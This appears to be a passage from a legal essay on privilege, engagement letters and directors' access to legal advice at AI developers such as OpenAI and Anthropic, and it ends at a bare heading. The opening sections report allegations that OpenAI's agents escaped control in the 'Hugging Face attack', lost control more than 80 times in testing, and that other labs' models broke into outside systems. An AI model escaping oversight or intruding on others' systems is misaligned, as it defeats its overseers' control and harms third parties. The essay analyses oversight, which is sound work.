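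On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. No court has tested these allegations, and many of the incidents could be trivial. But if the number is roughly right, the SSC should have received regular counts of the incidents and detailed descriptions of the serious ones. Whether it did is one of the more useful things the lawsuit could reveal.

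OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, but only OpenAI had promised two attorneys general that a nonprofit committee would oversee how it develops its models.

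Bonta brought the case under California's laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, so a judge could decide it without ruling on whether OpenAI kept the promises in the memorandum. He wants civil penalties, OpenAI's profits from practices he considers risky, and a court order to change how the company works.

The complaint refers to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI", even though the Foundation is supposed to check the PBC. The Foundation could respond that its directors did not run the tests and didn't know about the escapes. That might help it in court, but it would also be admitting that its oversight had not covered the tests, where the danger was.

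At least one of the Foundation's directors, Christiano, has little reason to dispute the state's general concern. The complaint quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The same words appear in the statement Christiano published on the day he joined the board.

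## Commissioning advice and settling who owns it

If the OpenAI Foundation answers California's lawsuit by arguing that nobody told its directors about the escaped agents, it will need its own lawyers, because one firm could hardly make that argument while also defending OpenAI Group PBC. The same conflict can arise whenever a director or trustee asks for safety advice, and it is much easier to resolve in the adviser's contract than after a dispute has begun.

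### Client, privilege and property

In the invented case, the directors hired a law firm to find out whether a manager had left alarming test results out of the board's papers. Once the firm has finished its report, the chief executive, the directors and the manager may each think the report is theirs, but "theirs" could mean three different things.

When a company hires a lawyer, her client is the company itself, even though she takes instructions from its directors and officers. The chief executive is therefore not her client, even if he signed the contract. A manager she interviews isn't her client either, and a careful lawyer will tell him so before the interview and add that the company alone can decide whether to reveal what he tells her. Lawyers call this an *Upjohn* warning, after the Supreme Court case.

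The privilege belongs to the client. A company can only act through people, so its board or managers decide whether to keep the report confidential or waive the privilege.

Ownership of the report itself is a separate matter. California's ethics rules require a lawyer to hand over the client's file when the work ends, including any experts' reports, whether or not the client has paid for them. But whoever wrote a report usually keeps the copyright unless a contract transfers it. An outside laboratory could therefore own the copyright in its assessment but be unable to publish it because it promised the company confidentiality. A former director who still has a copy normally owns neither the copyright nor the privilege.

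| Document | Who commissioned it | Who controls any privilege | Who owns it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety team's memo | The company, from its own staff | Usually there is none | The company |
| Laboratory's assessment, under a direct contract | The company, as a customer | Usually there is none | Whoever the contract names; otherwise the laboratory usually keeps the copyright |
| Law firm's investigation | The client named in the engagement letter | That client | The client can demand the file; the firm usually keeps the copyright |
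| Opinion from a director's personal lawyer | The director | The director | The director can demand the file; the lawyer usually keeps the copyright |

### When new people take over

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) is the leading US Supreme Court case on who controls a company's privilege. A federal regulator was investigating whether officers of a Chicago commodity broker had taken customers' money. The firm went into bankruptcy, and the regulator questioned its former lawyer, Gary Weintraub. He answered many questions but refused 23, citing the firm's privilege. The bankruptcy trustee then waived the privilege over the objections of Frank McGhee, the firm's former sole director.

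The Court sided with the trustee. He had taken over the work that managers do in a healthy company, and if the old directors had kept control of the privilege, they could have used it to hide their own misconduct.

The rule for solvent companies matters more for AI developers, and both sides in *Weintraub* accepted it. A company's officers and directors control its privilege, and that control passes to their successors after a takeover, a stockholder revolt or normal succession. The new managers can waive the privilege even for what their predecessors told the lawyers, and the predecessors can't stop them. Whoever is in charge must use the privilege in the company's interests, not their own.

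A body that appoints directors therefore has some indirect power over legal advice. The OpenAI Foundation could replace every director of the PBC, and the new directors would control all the PBC's legal advice, including any advice on how to resist the Foundation. Anthropic's trustees could gain similar access if the directors they chose formed a majority and were willing to share the advice. The same rule means that a board that commissions a damning report on its chief executive can't stop a later board, friendlier to the executive, from keeping the report confidential.

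The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar result for mergers in *Great Hill v. SIG Growth* (2013). Great Hill, an investment firm, had bought a payments company called Plimus and later accused the sellers of fraud. It found emails on Plimus's computers in which Plimus and its lawyers discussed the sale, and the sellers claimed that these were privileged. Chancellor Leo Strine ruled against them because Delaware's merger statute passes all of a company's "privileges" to the surviving company, and he saw no reason to exclude attorney-client privilege. He pointed out that the sellers could have kept the emails by saying so in the merger agreement. The court enforced such a clause in 2019.

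Directors of an AI developer that is about to be sold should therefore assume that the buyer will control every legal opinion on the safety of its models. This is mostly good for safety, since the buyer needs to know what it is buying. It is more awkward if the directors had asked their lawyers whether they could refuse the sale because they thought the buyer reckless.

### One law firm for the Foundation and the PBC

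A parent organization and its subsidiary often share lawyers, which saves money and is usually harmless. In *Teleglobe* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware considered what happens when the two end up in a dispute. BCE, a Canadian telecommunications group, had been financing a fiber-optic network that its subsidiary Teleglobe was building, but stopped in 2002. Teleglobe's American subsidiaries went bankrupt and sued BCE. They demanded documents from BCE's lawyers, arguing that the same lawyers had advised the whole corporate group.

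The court held that under Delaware law, two clients who share a lawyer on the same matter can withhold the advice from outsiders, but not from each other if one sues the other. Neither can waive the privilege over their shared communications without the other's consent. But belonging to the same corporate family didn't prove that BCE's lawyers had represented the subsidiaries on the decision to stop paying, so the court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether they had. It also advised parent companies to get separate lawyers for a subsidiary once their interests diverge.

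At OpenAI, those interests could diverge over something as routine as restarting a hacking test. The PBC might want to restart it, while Zico Kolter thinks his Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must approve first. Each side would need a lawyer to interpret the contract that gives the committee its approval right. A firm that represented both would normally have to share with each client whatever it learned from the other, and it couldn't advise either one on how to win the dispute.

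Hiring two firms would solve only part of the problem, because the nine directors who sit on both boards would hear both sets of advice. Bret Taylor, as chair of the Foundation, would still know what he learned as chair of the PBC. The Foundation's lawyer would probably have to advise Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, without the other directors present.

Two directors can't normally hire a lawyer on the Foundation's behalf unless its board has authorized them to. The written consent that set out the SSC's powers in 2024 may give that authorization, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it. If the consent doesn't let the committee hire lawyers, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of colleagues on the other side of the dispute.

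The overlap also makes the *Teleglobe* rule less useful to the Foundation. The rule gives both clients access to the files when one sues the other, but the shared directors would have to approve a suit against a company they also run.

### The advice behind Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had been discussing his conduct with Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, they asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't send it to Altman.

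Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from one executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever testified that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A lawyer running a proper investigation would have interviewed those people, and probably Altman too, before the vote.

It is less clear what the board's lawyers told it to do. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports trial testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the board followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, but the experts in the article thought poor governance was the likelier explanation. Sutskever's testimony supports them. He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the episode "amateur city",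 according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

But the experts' explanation doesn't rule out bad advice. The board's lawyers might have recommended a fuller inquiry and been ignored, or might have told the directors they could act at once. The advice would be the best evidence of which happened, but the directors who received it no longer control it.

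Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. If the lawyers represented the nonprofit, as a board's lawyers normally would, control of their advice passed to the new board under *Weintraub*. In that case, the departing directors could no longer publish the advice to defend their decision or stop the new board from publishing it to embarrass them. They would have kept control only of advice from lawyers they had hired for themselves.

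Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, so he became one of the people who control the advice on whether to dismiss him. He would have to put the nonprofit's interests ahead of his own in any decision about that advice, most obviously by leaving the decision to the other directors. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, so the privilege probably belongs to the Foundation and not to the PBC, unless the lawyers also represented OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2023.

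### WilmerHale's review

The old board held out for and got an independent investigation, a seat for D'Angelo and a say in choosing new directors, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. But the departing directors did not run the investigation. A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale, a large law firm, on December 8, 2023, so the committee was the client. Taylor and Summers had not taken part in Altman's dismissal, but they had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, so they had some interest in what the firm concluded about the dismissal.

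OpenAI announced the results three months later. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and "advisors to the prior Board". It found that the directors dismissed Altman after a breakdown in trust and acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

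These findings are compatible with almost any view of the dismissal. A board can have the right to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so the two findings about discretion do not settle whether it chose well. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That finding can be accurate even though the published summary omits an accusation relevant to safety. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about the deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed new models. Sutskever testified that he had heard this secondhand and didn't know whether the model in question had gone through the DSB. A reviewer could reasonably class the accusation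 as a question of honesty, but a director overseeing safety would want to know whether it was true.

OpenAI described several briefings that WilmerHale gave the committee but mentioned no written report. *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (PYMNTS, February 2026), relaying Reuters, referred to a report that OpenAI had not made public. An oral briefing leaves fewer documents for an opponent to demand, but also fewer for later directors to read. If WilmerHale wrote no full report, a newcomer such as Christiano would have to rely on the firm's notes or on the memories of the people it briefed.

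### What the courts made OpenAI disclose

Musk's lawyers sought the OpenAI board's records and obtained some of them. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's dismissal because they were relevant to Musk's claims, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

Sutskever had also written a critical memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. When one of Musk's lawyers asked Sutskever who had copies, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to reveal anything he had learned from his lawyers. Musk's lawyer correctly objected that giving a document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Sutskever had written the memo for the board, so it was evidence of what the directors had read, much like the test log in the invented case. MLex (2025) reported that on October 31 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld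 Hixson's order that Sutskever produce the memo.

OpenAI had published conclusions from WilmerHale's review that helped it, while keeping the rest confidential. Musk asked the judge to keep the review from the jury, partly because of what his lawyers called selective privilege disclosures. He argued that jurors might trust a prominent law firm's name instead of weighing the facts.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California mostly agreed with him. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results or the board resolutions connected with the review. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the investigation to support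 its case, the jury would need a second trial to find out how good the investigation was.

She did not decide whether OpenAI had waived privilege by publishing the summary. Courts tend to find waiver more readily when a party uses its lawyers' advice in a lawsuit than when it only announces a conclusion to the press, because using the advice in court forces the opponent to contest evidence it can't see. In a separate copyright case, a magistrate judge went further and found that OpenAI had waived privilege by putting its good faith at issue, even though it did not plan to rely on any particular advice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). A court later vacated that ruling.

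Directors face the same choice if they want to defend a release by pointing to legal advice. Delaware law protects directors who reasonably rely on experts, but a director who says in court that she relied on her lawyer will normally have to show what the lawyer said. A board that expects to use a report to prove it was careful should have the report written for outsiders to read.

Testimony about the advice can also reach parties in other lawsuits. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who had made the vacated privilege ruling, ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs depositions from the Musk case, including Altman's and Brockman's, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported.

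### Hiring experts through lawyers

Most safety questions need an engineer more than a lawyer. Companies often have the lawyer hire the engineer in the hope that privilege will cover the engineer's work, as it sometimes does.

The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had told him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The federal appeals court in New York threw out the sentence. Judge Henry Friendly compared Kovel to an interpreter. A client who speaks no English doesn't lose the privilege by bringing someone to translate for the lawyer, and complicated accounts can be as hard for a lawyer to follow as a foreign language. But privilege doesn't apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

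The same court set a clearer limit in *United States v. Ackert* (1999). A company's tax lawyer had talked to an investment banker about a deal the banker had proposed. The court held that the conversations were not privileged because the lawyer wanted information the client didn't have, not help understanding what the client had told him.

An expert who explains the company's own test logs to its lawyer is fairly close to the accountant in Kovel. A laboratory that runs 200 new attempts to get dangerous help from a model looks more like the banker, because it produces new information. If the directors then use the results to decide whether to launch, they probably want the laboratory's advice rather than the lawyer's, whoever signed the contract.

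Many documents mix legal advice with business advice. In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California held that such a document is privileged only if its primary purpose was to give or get legal advice. The case concerned a law firm that had advised a client on tax and also prepared his tax return. The firm wanted a looser test that would protect a document created partly because of the need for legal advice. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in January 2023 without a ruling.

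Under this test, the safety team's memo recommending an eight-week delay would not be privileged, because its main purpose is to help the company decide whether to release a model. If in-house counsel added two paragraphs on whether a launch would break a safety statute, the company could probably black those out but would have to produce the rest. An investigation meant both to prepare for lawsuits and to prevent a repeat of the failure is a harder case. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protects an internal investigation if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even if it wasn't the main one. The California judges left open whether they would follow that approach in a close case.

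California's state courts apply their own rule. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state supreme court looked at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, and protected a law firm's entire opinion letter, including the facts in it. Opponents could still get those facts from other sources. How well a report is protected may therefore depend on which court hears the dispute.

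### The Capital One report

Capital One lost a dispute over an expert's report in 2020, after a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to respond to incidents. After discovering the breach in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which signed a new agreement with Mandiant and the bank. The new agreement covered the same kinds of work on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now work under the lawyers' direction and send its report to them.

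Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One claimed that the report was work product, prepared because of expected litigation. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia accepted that the bank expected lawsuits but thought Mandiant would have written much the same report without them. Capital One had first paid for the work from a retainer that it classed as a business expense, and later moved the cost to its legal budget. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order.

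AI developers could easily repeat this. Suppose a developer pays a laboratory to test every new model and, after a serious escape, has its law firm rehire the laboratory to run the same tests. A court would probably treat the lawyers' involvement as a formality. The developer would have a better chance if the law firm hired different people under a new contract to answer questions that only the lawyers needed answered.

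Target, the retailer, had more success using two teams after its 2013 breach. One team from Verizon investigated for the payment-card companies. Another worked for Target's lawyers, and in 2015 a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota protected most of that team's work. But he ordered Target to produce emails in which its chief executive updated the board on the breach, because they were ordinary business reports. An AI company's board should expect the same treatment of an email from its chief executive about an escaped model.

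### Choosing the client and who pays

The engagement letter is the contract between a law firm and its client, and its most important line names the client. The simplest choice is to name the company. The firm then gets access to staff and documents without much argument, and the company can act on the findings at once. But the people who run the company, including any executive the report criticizes, then control the report.

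Naming a committee of directors without a stake in the outcome reduces that problem. The committee can hear the findings first and, if the board has given it the authority, decide what to do with them. But committees dissolve, so the letter should specify who controls the report afterwards. Otherwise the full board will probably claim it.

A committee that oversees a review can also be the client of the advisers who work on it. Outside advisers helped OpenAI review the Hugging Face incident under the SSC's oversight. If the PBC hired them, it controls any privileged advice they give, whatever the committee's role, but if the committee hired them on the Foundation's behalf, the Foundation controls that advice. The second arrangement would give the committee a stronger position in a disagreement, though the advisers might have to negotiate with the PBC for access that its own lawyers would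 have had automatically.

Trustees and nonprofit directors need separate lawyers only for some questions. Anthropic's trustees, for example, can probably rely on the company's lawyer to tell them whether a new safety statute applies to its models. They need their own lawyer to advise them on whether they may remove a director, or whether the company may refuse them a document. A separate lawyer can take their side and doesn't have to tell the company what they are thinking. Using one duplicates work and adds some delay, which matters when a launch is three weeks away. The trustees could reduce the delay by hiring a firm before they need it.

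Two clients with separate lawyers can share some advice without losing the privilege if they have a common legal interest, such as defending the same lawsuit. They should put the arrangement in writing and share the advice through their lawyers. The Foundation and the PBC could share advice this way when opposing California on points where they agree. The arrangement wouldn't cover a dispute between them over which was to blame.

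Paying a lawyer doesn't make someone her client. American ethics rules let someone else pay if the client agrees and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment or learn the client's secrets. Sutskever didn't know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI, which a commenter on his transcript found strange. Companies often pay for lawyers who represent their current and former directors, but he should have known who was paying for his.

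Anthropic's trustees may need the company to pay for their legal advice, because their trust may have little cash of its own. But a company can punish an unwelcome lawyer by paying late or questioning every hour billed. Itemized bills can also reveal what the trustees are considering, for example if an entry lists six hours of research on removing a director. The engagement letter should fix the budget in advance and have the firm send the company only a total, leaving the trustees to check the details.

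### Deciding who can read it and what to write down

A short list of readers makes privilege easier to defend, but it also keeps the findings from people who could use them. If a law firm learns that testers routinely send alarming results to a manager who doesn't forward them, the testers need to know to send them elsewhere. The engagement letter could limit the full legal report to the directors and a few named executives, and require the firm to write separate instructions for everyone who needs to change what they do.

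It should also name any overseers who will read the report. If a company shows its lawyers' report to a trustee only later, someone could argue that the trustee was an outsider and that the company waived its privilege. That argument is much weaker if the trustees and the company are joint clients from the start. But joint clients can't keep the advice from each other if they later sue each other, so a company may refuse to include trustees in an investigation that could lead to a dispute with them.

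Two reports would probably work best for most safety investigations. The factual report would record the test results, who saw them and when, and what failed. It would give no legal advice, and the company would assume that an opponent might read it one day. The legal report would cover whether anyone broke the law, who might sue and how strong their case would be. Directors, trustees and engineers could then use the facts without anyone deciding each time whether sharing them might expose the legal advice.

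Plaintiffs would use the factual report too. A clear account of how a warning got lost would save their lawyers months of work, and employees might say less if they expected outsiders to read their accounts. A company facing a large lawsuit may therefore reasonably decide to keep its interviews privileged. But privilege never covered the underlying facts, and a company that puts its only clear account of a safety failure in a legal memo makes it harder for its own staff to learn from the failure.

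Splitting the reports takes discipline. The factual report stops being reliable if the lawyers edit it to make the company look better. If the engineers add a paragraph on legal liability, the company will have to argue over that paragraph later. Using two teams, as Target did, separates the reports more cleanly, but it costs more and the teams may reach different conclusions.

### Planning for a change of board

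Under *Weintraub*, whoever controls the company next will control its report, and an engagement letter can only partly change that. The sellers of a company can keep the privilege over their own deal by contract, as *Great Hill* suggested. It is much more doubtful that an outgoing board could reserve the privilege against its successors, because the advice belongs to the company and the new directors have to be able to run the company.

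A board can still make a report harder to suppress by having the Foundation or the trust commission it, so that replacing the company's directors would not change the client. That would help less at OpenAI, where most directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The engagement letter could also require the law firm to deliver the factual report to named overseers by a fixed date, even if the board changes first. A new board could not undo that disclosure once it was made.

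The company could go further and agree by contract to publish the factual report within, say, 60 days of its completion, with personal details and dangerous technical information removed. This promise would reassure employees and the public that the investigation wasn't for show, but the directors would have to make it before knowing what the investigators would find. They might have to publish an accusation that later proved wrong, or give a plaintiff his best evidence. A new board might also break the promise, so someone outside the company would need the right to enforce it.

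OpenAI's departing directors might have been able to get such a promise in November 2023. They had enough bargaining power to secure an investigation, and Altman's side wanted a deal quickly because hundreds of employees were threatening to leave.

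## Obtaining advice as a director, trustee or stockholder

The engagement letter for an investigation can specify in advance who will see the findings, but companies get most of their legal advice without planning who else should see it. Suppose the general counsel in the invented case asks a law firm, three weeks before the launch, whether releasing the model would be lawful. The firm's lawyers read the test log, talk to the testers and write a 14-page memorandum. They conclude that the safeguards are inadequate, that a launch would probably break a state safety statute, and that the company has overstated its safeguards in public. They send the memorandum to the general counsel, who shows it only to the chief executive.

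To read safety advice that the company has obtained, a person needs a right to receive the company's documents and a reason why the company can't withhold the advice as privileged. A director normally has both, but trustees, former directors and stockholders often have only one.

### A director's access to legal advice

A Delaware director is entitled to see the legal advice her company receives while she serves. Laster (2013) explains in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, that all the directors are responsible for managing the company, so they are joint clients of its lawyers, and one joint client can't claim privilege against another.

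Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a co-founder of its largest stockholder. In March 2013 that stockholder announced that it would propose its own candidates for the board. The other directors then secretly worked on a deal to transfer a Miami Beach hotel to companies controlled by one of them. When Kalisman asked, he was told that nothing was being planned. He learned of the deal the day before the vote, from an email with nearly 400 pages of attachments. He sued, and the other directors claimed privilege over the lawyers' advice. Laster ordered them to produce the advice from before the vote, including the lawyers' internal discussions, and added that a law firm can't use work-product protection against its own client.

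Laster ruled two days after Kalisman filed his motion. A director who heard about the memorandum three weeks before a launch might therefore get a copy in time, even if she had to go to court.

The rule predates *Kalisman*. Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, traces it to *Kirby v. Kirby* (1987), in which one of four siblings on a board removed the other three. The court gave the three access to the legal advice from their time as directors. Their organization was a nonstock corporation, the form that Delaware charities normally take, so the rule very probably applies to the OpenAI Foundation too. If the Foundation's lawyers advised it on whether it could halt a launch, the nine directors it shares with the PBC could not simply keep that advice from Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

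A director can enforce her access under section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law. She needs a purpose reasonably related to her position, and a company that thinks her purpose is improper has to prove it. She may also be able to see advice from before she joined, depending on whether she needs it to carry out her duties now, according to *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (Fioravanti, 2024). Christiano now helps oversee a company that Sam Altman runs, so he could make a good case for seeing what WilmerHale told the nonprofit about Altman's honesty.

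### Three limits on that access

Laster recognized three ways a company can keep legal advice from a sitting director. One is an agreement made in advance, which investors often sign when they get a board seat. A new director should check whether a confidentiality agreement restricts what she may read as well as what she may repeat. It isn't clear how much access a director can sign away, because she still owes the company her informed judgment.

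The board can also set up a committee without her, as long as it does so openly and with her knowledge. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least for as long as its work requires. Laster left open whether the committee must update the other directors, and how long it can keep the advice secret after finishing its work.

This is the limit that a board majority could most easily abuse. The Foundation's nine shared directors could form a committee that excluded Kolter and Christiano and send it all advice about a disputed launch. Anthropic's executives would find this harder, because a majority of a full seven-member board would have to include at least one director elected by the trust. A court might well be suspicious of a committee that existed only to hide a safety memorandum from a director with no conflict of interest, but *Kalisman* doesn't settle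 the point, because Laster only assumed that the subcommittee in that case was valid.

The third limit is known adversity. A director who knows that her interests conflict with the company's on some matter can't reasonably think of the company's lawyers as her own on that matter. For example, a director negotiating to become chief executive of a rival developer could hardly expect to read the company's legal advice on competing with that rival.

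Voting against a launch does not put her in that position. In *Hyde Park*, Ira Weiss was one of three directors of FairXchange, a futures exchange that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase wanted to buy for $330 million. He opposed the sale, asked for an investment banker and was left out of discussions. Laster held that Weiss remained a client because nobody had told him that his interests were adverse. To change that, the company would have had to tell him clearly, and he could then have hired his own lawyer or contested the claim in court.

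A company also can't refuse to give a director advice because it fears a leak. Delaware courts presume that directors act in good faith and leave the company to sue one who doesn't. They might decide differently if the company had concrete evidence that the director planned to misuse the advice. Laster cited a director who represented a stockholder that wanted to sell its shares, and whose pay from that stockholder depended on the price.

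### Advice that executives keep to themselves

In the memorandum example, the general counsel and the chief executive have kept the document between them without a decision by the board or a committee. A 2020 dispute at WeWork, the office-rental company, established that management can't do this once a director asks for the document.

SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to rescue WeWork, partly by buying up to $3 billion of its stock from existing holders. It called off the purchase in April 2020, and a committee of two WeWork directors sued it in the company's name. SoftBank answered that the committee had no authority to sue. Every director admitted to a conflict of interest, so the board had management find two temporary directors, paid them $250,000 each for two months and asked them to decide. They decided that the lawsuit should end. The committee that had sued suspected SoftBank's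 influence, since SoftBank had chosen WeWork's chief executive. It asked for management's communications with the company's lawyers about the temporary directors' appointment.

Bouchard (2020), in *In re WeWork Litigation*, held that management cannot, on its own authority, withhold the company's privileged information from a director. Reed Smith (2020) explains that only a board or a committee can invoke the adversity limit, because officers work under the board's direction. Austin, Mukhi and Carlson (2020), in *Directors’ Right to Access Privileged Communication*, conclude that a company needs a formal board process, or some other board action showing "manifest adversity", before it can deny a director access. The first committee had not asked for the advice that the temporary directors got from their own lawyers, and that request would have been harder to grant.

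So a director who hears of the memorandum can insist on reading it. *WeWork* doesn't help a director who doesn't know the memorandum exists, but the law firm's own duties might. If a company's lawyer knows that an officer is about to break the law in a way likely to do the company substantial injury, American ethics rules generally require the lawyer to raise the matter with someone more senior, and if necessary with the board. At listed companies, federal securities rules add a similar duty for lawyers who find evidence of a serious violation of securities law or fiduciary duty. The firm that wrote the memorandum may therefore have to ask whether the directors have seen it.

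### Passing advice to the body that appointed the director

*Hyde Park* suggests that a director elected by Anthropic's trust is often allowed to show the memorandum to the trustees. Weiss was a partner in a venture capital firm and managed two of its funds, which together owned about 15 percent of FairXchange. The preferred stockholders, including the funds, had the right to choose one director and chose Weiss. The day after he formally demanded information about the Coinbase deal, a majority of those stockholders removed him. After the deal closed, the funds asked a court to determine what their shares had been worth, and FairXchange claimed privilege over the legal advice from Weiss's time on the board.

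Laster ordered FairXchange to produce the advice. He wrote that a human being "has only one brain", so Weiss couldn't forget what he knew as a director when he went to work as a fund manager. Delaware courts had long accepted that investors appoint directors partly to keep informed. FairXchange therefore could not reasonably expect to keep its advice confidential from the funds.

Carl Icahn tried to extend this reasoning later in 2023. His funds owned about 1.4 percent of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. Their nominee Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company, won a board seat in a contested election. Teno gave Icahn privileged material about an $8 billion acquisition, and the funds used it in a complaint against Illumina's other directors. Fioravanti struck the material from the complaint. He read the earlier cases as letting a director share advice with a stockholder when the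 stockholder put the director on the board through a contract or its own voting power, or when the director also controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties. Icahn's funds had too few votes to elect a director on their own, and Teno was only an employee. Fioravanti didn't rule out other situations, but he thought it mattered that Teno had agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from disclosing confidential information.

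Anthropic's trust fits the first situation quite well, because its single Class T share elects directors without anyone else's vote. The argument is a little weaker for the seat that also needs the nominating committee's consent. Anthropic could reply that sharing is allowed only when everyone understands that the director represents the stockholder, whereas the trust is supposed to choose independent directors. Anthropic may also have a code of conduct like Illumina's. A director who wants to brief the trustees should first read any such code and preferably get the board's written permission.

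The Foundation's position is stronger because it fits both situations. It appoints all of the PBC's directors, and nine of them are also its own directors. If the Foundation can obtain the PBC's legal advice, Kolter and Christiano should be able to obtain it as members of the Foundation's board, although no court has ruled on those two steps together. Their seats as non-voting observers at the PBC are less useful, because an observer isn't a director or a client, and company lawyers often ask observers to leave before they give advice.

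In *Hyde Park*, the funds were already in a lawsuit, where they could demand any relevant document that wasn't privileged. The court rejected the company's objection but did not give stockholders who appoint directors a general right to demand documents. A trustee could rely on the ruling to defend a conversation with a director, but if no director tells her anything, she still needs some other right to the memorandum.

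Whoever receives the advice can't pass it on freely either. Fioravanti quotes commentators who say that a director may share information with the stockholder that appointed her, but the stockholder can't spread it further. An investor that receives such information and keeps trading also risks breaking insider-trading rules, which is probably why many activist funds would prefer not to be told. Anthropic's trustees own no equity in the company, so the limit on trading matters little to them.

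California courts may be less willing than Delaware's to let directors share privileged advice. National Law Review's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* (2023) contrasts *Hyde Park* with *Coley v. Eskaton*, a 2020 California case in which a director of a nonprofit homeowners' association had passed its privileged advice to the developer she worked for. The court treated this as a breach of her duty to the association. A Delaware judge might have reached the same result, because the developer's interests were opposed to the association's. Still, a Delaware ruling that allows sharing may not protect a director in San Francisco.

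### What an ordinary stockholder can inspect

A stockholder with a single share can ask to inspect a Delaware company's records under section 220, whereas a suit to enforce the balancing duty requires a minimum holding. She needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some evidence of that wrongdoing.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records a stockholder can obtain. The amendments define the materials she may demand and set conditions for inspection, according to the legislature's official summary, quoted by the law blog Delaware Litigation. The materials include the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, annual financial statements, and papers given to the board in connection with its actions. The stockholder must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must specifically relate to that purpose.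 The company can require her to keep them confidential.

The law firm's memorandum is not on this list as long as only the general counsel and the chief executive have it. If a director obtains it and has it added to the papers for the launch vote, it becomes a board paper that a stockholder can request, though the company can still claim privilege. Executives therefore have a reason to keep awkward documents from the board. But directors who vote without the memorandum have a weaker claim to have been informed, so withholding it would leave them more exposed to a lawsuit.

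A stockholder who wants records outside the list has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. The test is easier to meet when the company lacks items such as board minutes or financial statements. Delaware Litigation explains that the court can then order the company to produce additional records that are necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose. A board that avoids taking minutes may therefore have to produce emails instead.

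The list includes agreements made under section 122(18), the 2024 provision that lets a company give stockholders approval rights by contract. At OpenAI, the unpublished contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right over the PBC looks like such an agreement. If it is, any PBC stockholder with a proper purpose could ask to see how the contract defines "safety and security", though nobody is known to have done so.

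### Good cause under *Garner*

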